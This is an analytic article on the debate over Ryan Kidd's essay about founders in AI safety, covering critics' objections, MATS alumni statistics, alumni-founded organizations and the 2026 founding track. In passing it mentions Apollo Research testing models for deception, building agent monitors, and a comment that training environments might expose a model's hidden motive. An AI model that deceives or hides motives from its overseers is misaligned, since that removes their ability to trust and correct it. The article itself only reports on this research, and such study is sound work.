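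Kidd and Nanda agreed on more than their exchange first suggests. Kidd agreed that strong researchers should lead research startups, and in January he told The Cognitive Revolution that founding a research nonprofit takes "a ton of research experience" and credible references. He still thinks people can learn field-building, advocacy or product development on the job, and that the bar for them "might be surprisingly low". But the people he named as having built the best field-building organizations, including himself, had all done similar work before. His examples are much stronger evidence for pairing a manager with a researcher, which Nanda also accepts, than for starting without experience.

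Kidd thinks a healthy field would have many small startups, most of which would fail, and expects experiments with venture capital to lead to good directions in interpretability. One commenter replied that few safety ideas can attract venture capital, so founders would end up with ideas that sound good to investors and do nothing for safety. Kidd answered "Maybe so!" and named Goodfire as a for-profit startup he liked and Softmax as one he probably didn't. His answer leaves open how founders or investors would tell the two kinds of startup apart in advance.

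### When founders make things worse

A commenter whom Kidd calls Cleo argued that AI safety founders should avoid risk. A venture capitalist can lose only what they invested but might gain a hundred times as much, so it makes sense to back many risky startups and let a few winners pay for the rest. In AI safety, the possible harm is as unlimited as the possible benefit, so a few disasters could outweigh all the successes. Cleo also mentioned the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each take a risky step alone, the one who most overestimates its value is the most likely to take it.

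Kidd replied that a safety startup would struggle to do significant harm because the whole economy is already pushing AI forward. That is a reasonable answer for most small nonprofits. But he made exceptions for a new frontier AI company and a "toxic" advocacy group, and perhaps for two startups, Mechanize and Calaveras. Cleo's argument depends on rare, large cases like these, so saying that most startups are harmless doesn't refute it.

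Habryka considered the founders of Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind the central examples of founders in AI safety. Kidd's list began with research nonprofits such as Redwood and METR and left those companies out. Much of the argument depends on which examples are chosen, because if the companies count, some of the field's most successful founders have also sped up the technology that worries AI safety researchers.

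Habryka expected that encouraging young people to found something would mostly produce companies selling training environments to AI labs. These environments are simulated tasks on which a model practices and earns rewards. Kidd knew of only two such startups with roots in AI safety, compared with about 150 organizations promoting safety. Habryka replied that the business had only recently become very profitable and offered to bet that many more would appear within one or two years. Kidd's count covers only existing startups, so it can't settle a prediction about a new market. A third commenter thought environments designed with safety in mind could do some good, since signs of a hidden motive would stand out more in a model that rarely misbehaves by accident. Habryka thought most environments would just make models more capable.

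Someone who helped the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organization, recruit at workshops between 2018 and 2020 described how recruitment can backfire. Their clearest success was a participant who began with little interest in AI safety and ended by deciding to work on it. A few months later, the participant left a job outside machine learning to work on making AI more capable at OpenAI. The helper still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm. But they argued that recruiters who change someone's career after a few conversations know little about what that person will do next, and that the people who are easiest to persuade may also be the most confused.

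Kidd said he shared this fear. He took some comfort from his estimate that only about 2 percent of MATS alumni work on AI capabilities at frontier labs. But he conceded that OpenAI had a better reputation among safety researchers when the workshops took place, and that companies MATS alumni join today might come to look just as bad. He didn't know what to do about this beyond urging people to question their assumptions and choose careers deliberately. The 2 percent figure is therefore reassuring only if today's judgement of which jobs are harmful holds up, and Kidd in effect accepts the objection as a downside of growth.

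Jeremy's version of the worry applies even if no one joins an AI company. He thinks founders of new organizations are especially prone to slip from the real problem to an easier one. A founder who does so takes their staff along, so the multiplier effect makes the loss larger. Kidd's reply dealt with how MATS picks mentors and did not address founders.

### Who tells founders whether they are right

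Several critics raised the lack of a market. An ordinary startup that builds something useless runs out of customers, but according to one commenter, a safety nonprofit gets its feedback from funders, AI companies and prestige in the San Francisco Bay Area. The commenter argued that the companies largely determine prestige, that only Open Philanthropy could pay for growth on the scale Kidd wants, and that Open Philanthropy's outlook was close to Anthropic's. On this view, people who mainly want to found something would tend toward whatever the companies and their sympathizers already endorse. The commenter had more faith in "reluctant founders", researchers who start a team because they see work that needs doing and can't do it alone, and doubted that Kidd's proposals would attract them.

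Kidd liked the comment and answered that MATS guards against this with its reserved places and a selection committee that includes people who disagree. He expected the field to become less narrow as it grew and diversified. MATS's measures may well broaden its research, but they don't change who funds new organizations or decides which ones survive.

His remarks on Into AI Safety show why this is hard to judge from outside. He said other funders struggle to find anything worth supporting that Coefficient Giving has missed, but also that many projects that deserve money don't get it, partly because founders can't work out how to reach the network of advisors. Both can be true if other funders mostly rely on the same network, but those funders are then unlikely to find the projects it overlooks.

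Another commenter agreed that the field undervalues building but thought Kidd's advice would lead people to build the wrong things. The commenter argued that people should found organizations to work on problems everyone else is neglecting. Asking around won't reveal these problems, because people who could see them would already be working on them. Incubators, investors and people giving feedback on a pitch mostly know what the field already thinks, so a founder who asks them will end up starting another company for testing AI models.

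Kidd disputed both halves of this. He said that criticism of a pitch can reveal blind spots, and that he and many other founders and funders have long lists of things they want someone to build. He also saw nothing wrong with another testing company, because there were only three or four of a decent size and they had to cover everything from biological weapons to the manipulation of people. His point about testing companies is convincing, because useful work doesn't have to be original. The lists are a weaker answer. They show that some known gaps lack a founder, but the problems on them are not ones that everybody has overlooked.

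### From founders to Amplifiers

Kidd still held his position in January 2026, when he told The Cognitive Revolution that the field strongly needs founders and has plenty of money for them. Soon afterwards he told Into AI Safety that the essay had drawn a lot of backlash, including "a lot of valid points", but he still thought the demand that founders also be excellent researchers and constant posters on LessWrong showed an academic bias. He didn't specify which criticisms he accepted.

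But Kidd's emphasis had shifted. When asked about the easiest opportunities in field-building, he named Amplifiers. Founders by then had incubators such as Catalyze Impact and Seldon Lab, but nobody had a good training program for Amplifiers, despite the demand for them. He thought such a program might look very different from a research fellowship, because Amplifiers produce results by helping other people rather than by writing papers.

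Kidd still thought founders lacked a clear path. A researcher can publish a good paper, get a reference from a senior figure and apply for a grant. A founder also needs references and credible work, and may then receive three to six months of seed money to build a first version. This is why he cares about introductions and shared offices. Established researchers are therefore usually the first to judge a founder, as his critics feared.

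When Haimes asked what was overhyped in AI safety, Kidd answered security and governance, because "the market will provide for most AI security things". That answer is in tension with his essay, where he had used the boom in AI security startups as evidence that the field needed founders quickly. If the market will provide most of that work anyway, the case for founders depends more on work customers won't pay for, where feedback is weakest.

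Founders have since gained more of the support he asked for. In April 2026, *Resources for starting and growing an AI safety org* (Robertson, Elverlin and colleagues, 2026) announced a public directory of fiscal sponsors, incubators, investors and guides. Kidd had suggested the directory because he kept sending the same links to potential founders. On September 2 the field-building organization Kairos announced that it had raised $50 million, according to *Building the field of AI safety*, an index of forum posts. One commenter on Kidd's essay had already doubted that the field still undervalued founding, given how much was going on. A single large sum doesn't prove that commenter right, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that funders are holding field-builders back.

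## Organizations founded by alumni and the 2026 founding track

In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd estimated that about 80 percent of MATS alumni worked in AI safety, thought 2 percent worked on capabilities at frontier labs, and said about 10 percent had founded something. MATS has published similar figures since 2024, but each set covers a different group of people.

### Where the alumni went

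| Figures | Alumni covered | In AI safety | Co-founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, early to mid 2024 | 72 who replied, from the first four programs | 78% | – |
| Call for applicants, autumn 2025 | Finished before 2025 | 80% | 10% |
| Call for applicants, August 2026 | Finished before 2026 | 75% | 10% (group not stated) |

Only the 2024 survey has a published method. MATS asked everyone from its first four programs about their careers, and 46 percent replied. People who had left the field probably had less reason to answer, so 78 percent may be too high for the whole group. The figure also combines the 49 percent of respondents who were working or interning on alignment or control with the 29 percent who were doing alignment research independently, which often means living on short grants. One respondent had tried independent research and found it too stressful to continue.

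Scholars who took the spring 2024 extension had a similar mix of outcomes. According to MATS's retrospective, 61 percent were working full-time on AI safety within five months of finishing. But a third were independent researchers, only 6 percent worked at technical safety organizations, and 17 percent had no job yet. Most had hoped to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to join one and did.

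In August 2026, MATS reported 631 alumni and said that 75 percent of those who finished before 2026 worked in AI safety or security. It did not explain how it collected the data or what counted as working in the field. A year earlier, it had reported 80 percent for those who finished before 2025. The newer figure adds the two 2025 cohorts, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that older alumni are leaving the field. MATS had 446 alumni at the start of 2026, about 175 of them from those cohorts. If the older alumni stayed at 80 percent, about two-thirds of the 2025 scholars must have been in the field to bring the overall figure to 75 percent. This is a rough estimate, and some of those scholars had barely finished their extensions.

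Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* gives an outside count that agrees with MATS's but is too imprecise to confirm it. Clay went through 647 LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships, 218 from MATS, and found that about 80 percent of people were still working in AI safety. He didn't formally define AI safety work, relied partly on AI tools to extract the data, and called the result "directional". People who list a safety fellowship on LinkedIn are also probably more likely than others to have stayed in the field.

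Kidd estimates that 22 percent of all alumni do safety work at for-profit companies. This includes startups, so it doesn't show how many work at the large AI companies. He first told a worried commenter that 27 percent worked at frontier labs, then corrected this to 27 percent of alumni in AI safety working at for-profit companies of any kind, which is 22 percent of all alumni.

The 2 percent figure for capabilities work depends on what counts as capabilities work. Three alumni in the 2024 survey put themselves in that category. One worked on "alignment and pretraining" at Anthropic, another was on its pretraining team, and the third was helping safety startups at an incubator. Two of the three replied too late for MATS to include them in its statistics, so its published share was only 1.4 percent. Clay estimated that 4.5 percent of people from all nine fellowships worked at frontier labs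 outside an explicit safety team. His figure may include people in policy or operations, so it doesn't contradict Kidd's.

### Four organizations and their founders' accounts

Marius Hobbhahn was a scholar in the Winter 2022–23 cohort, under Evan Hubinger, and now runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. He says on MATS's alumni page that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". He explains that founders need to know and trust each other, and that MATS let them see one another's work for months without committing to anything. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and setting up a team to build products that monitor AI agents. It has since opened a San Francisco office, and that September it posted on its website about Hobbhahn's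 testimony to the US Senate.

Jesse Hoogland's organization, Timaeus, applies singular learning theory to alignment. This branch of mathematics relates how a network learns to the geometry of the settings that fit its training data. While at MATS, Hoogland became interested in how AI systems develop during training, and he then helped organize two conferences from which the research agenda grew. In the 2024 survey, the respondent for Timaeus was more cautious about MATS's influence than Hobbhahn was for Apollo, calling it "very hard to say". The respondent thought that something like the agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later. Timaeus was still active in January 2026, when it advertised for researchers and engineers and listed hubs in Berkeley, Melbourne and London.

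PRISM Eval built an automated system for attacking AI models to expose their weaknesses. In the survey, a founder said that MATS had sped up its creation by more than six months and made it much better, and that it might not have existed otherwise. A co-founder has since moved to WeaveMind, a new company at the incubator Seldon Lab.

Thomas Larsen attended MATS twice, worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and left to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organization. He says he learned about alignment more than three times as fast at MATS as he would have alone, but he doesn't connect the program with founding the center. He now works at the AI Futures Project. It is unclear from MATS's profile of him whether the center is still operating.

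MATS has not publicly linked any organization to a scholar from the two 2025 cohorts. The six startups it named in autumn 2025 (Apollo, Atla AI, Timaeus, Leap Labs, Theorem Labs and Workshop Labs) were all started by people who had finished MATS before 2025. It has since added Simplex and Resolution to its examples without naming the founders' cohorts. A year is also a short time to start an organization, especially for scholars who spent most of it on the extension.

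### What the 10 percent measures

Ten percent of the alumni who finished before 2025 is about 27 people. In August 2026 MATS again said 10 percent, but didn't say which alumni it meant. That would be about 45 people if MATS meant those who finished before 2026, and about 63 if it meant all 631 alumni. MATS also counts more than 30 "initiatives" founded by alumni, but doesn't define the term.

The wording also varies. MATS's calls for applicants refer to active AI safety startups, while Kidd referred in a fundraising appeal to "orgs or teams", which could include a new team inside an existing company. A count of active startups leaves out those that closed, so it doesn't show how often alumni startups fail.

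Kidd doesn't credit MATS with the 10 percent. He wrote that he had done little for founders beyond giving one lightning talk per program and inviting anyone interested to chat with him. He expected that most founders had already been interested in starting something. To separate the program's effect from its selection of likely leaders, someone would have to compare scholars with similar applicants who narrowly missed a place. Kidd has discussed random admission in forum comments and set out the case for such a trial, but MATS has not published one.

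The founders' accounts are better evidence of causation because they describe how MATS helped. Apollo's is the most persuasive, since sharing an office with many researchers plausibly makes it easier to meet co-founders. But MATS publishes these accounts partly to attract applicants, and people it didn't help have little reason to write one. The accounts support the claim that MATS made a few organizations possible, but they don't show that it caused one in ten alumni to become founders.

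Apollo and Timaeus also came out of an ordinary research program, long before MATS did much to support founders. Researchers who want to start a research group may therefore need little more than colleagues and a mentor. A separate track has more to offer people who are not researchers, because the main program was not designed to admit them.

### The Founding and Field-Building track

MATS opened such a track with its Autumn 2026 program, which ran from September 28 to December 4. MATS's *Founding and Field-Building* makes a case close to the one in Kidd's essay, but with more emphasis on managers, so it is a case for Amplifiers as much as for founders. It says that management and scaling increasingly hold back important organizations, that there are more promising ideas than "general managers" to champion them, and that money is arriving faster than the field can use it.

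The track has three pathways, and MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* describes three kinds of applicant: founders, field-builders and "high-agency generalists". Fellows' work depends heavily on their mentor. BlueDot Impact's stream is the closest to founding in the usual sense. Its fellows spend the first week or two deciding what to build and the rest of the program building it, with at least two half-hour meetings a week. Halcyon, which funds and helps launch safety organizations, wants fellows to arrive with rough ideas for a product or organization and test them on the market. Its partners meet fellows for 45 minutes every other week.

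Other places in the track are closer to jobs at existing organizations. Halcyon's generalists search through thousands of people in its database to find matches for the companies it supports. Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit concerned with the welfare of AI systems, wants generalists to run events or help with its research and communications. The SL5 Task Force is working with frontier AI labs to prototype a highly secure data center, and expects new organizations to spin out of the work. These places may train good managers, but counting everyone in the track as a founder would overstate how much founding happens.

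As in 2025, applicants fill in a general form before applying to streams, but they now choose one or more tracks first and complete evaluations for each. For the next round, the form also asked for two references. After a central review, mentors can set further tests before final interviews. MATS accepts relevant operational experience in place of research potential, and doesn't require previous work in AI safety.

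Mentors differ on how much experience they want. BlueDot's mentor is open to a wide range of backgrounds but asks for hard work, excellent communication and a "burning desire to make AI go well". Halcyon asks its generalists for at least five years in recruiting, business operations or similar work. For the following round, MATS added a stream that requires either an impressive record outside the field, such as helping to scale a startup as an early employee, or experience running something like a safety fellowship. These requirements partly address Neel Nanda's worry about inexperienced founders, but an impressive business career doesn't provide the AI safety knowledge he had in mind.

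Autumn fellows received $5,000 a month, a computing budget of $8,000 a month, housing, meals and travel, according to MATS. The listed benefits don't include seed money for a new organization, which a founder is likely to need more than computing. Fellows could also apply for the usual extension, but its rules are still those of a research program. MATS's *Autumn 2026* offers it to fellows who show "strong research potential".

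The program ended on December 4, 2026, and MATS has not yet published any results from the track. Readers could learn little even from a list of new organizations at this stage, since ten weeks is enough time to start a project but not to find out whether it works.

The track will continue in Winter 2027, which runs for twelve weeks, from January 19 to April 10, with a higher stipend of $6,400 a month. Mentors for the founding track include Oliver Habryka, despite his criticism of Kidd's essay. MATS also points applicants to lists of project ideas from Hobbhahn, Coefficient Giving and others. These lists will help people who lack an idea, but they won't reassure the critics who feared that founders would build what funders and established researchers already want.

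### The wider expansion

The founding track is a small part of MATS's growth in 2026. The Summer program was its largest yet, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors according to MATS, up from 98 scholars and 57 mentors a year earlier. The number of mentors grew faster than the number of fellows, so the ratio fell from 1.7 fellows per mentor to 1.2. The Autumn program was the first under a new schedule of three cohorts a year and introduced a biosecurity track.

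In August 2026 MATS opened applications for a residency of six to 24 months for experienced researchers, with up to 30 places a year. One of its three branches, Incubation, is for people starting a research agenda or an organization. At least one member of each team must show relevant safety research or evidence of research ability. This requirement is close to what Nanda recommended and stricter than that of the founding track, where a manager can apply without a researcher. The first residents are due to start in early 2027.

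### Who took up Kidd's other proposals

Most of the visible response to the essay has come from Kidd or from organizations he works with. MATS now introduces founders to advisors and investors, as he had urged, through mentors such as Halcyon. Kidd lists himself as MATS's chief executive since 2026. He has also advised Halcyon Futures since 2025 and joined the board of another incubator, Catalyze Impact, in 2026. Kidd also came up with the idea for the founders' directory from Robertson and colleagues.

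Other developments match his proposals but have no clear link to the essay. *Building the field of AI safety* lists an August 2026 report on a career fair and "builders summit" in San Francisco. The host of Into AI Safety replied to the essay by inviting founders onto the show, but said he had already interviewed quite a few founders.

Kidd acknowledged that Open Philanthropy's calls for proposals already allowed new organizations, so his complaint about funders was mainly about emphasis. Kairos's $50 million doesn't show that any funder has changed its calls as he asked. Career advisers have responded least visibly, with no clear sign that 80,000 Hours or Probably Good, the two he named, has changed its advice because of the essay.
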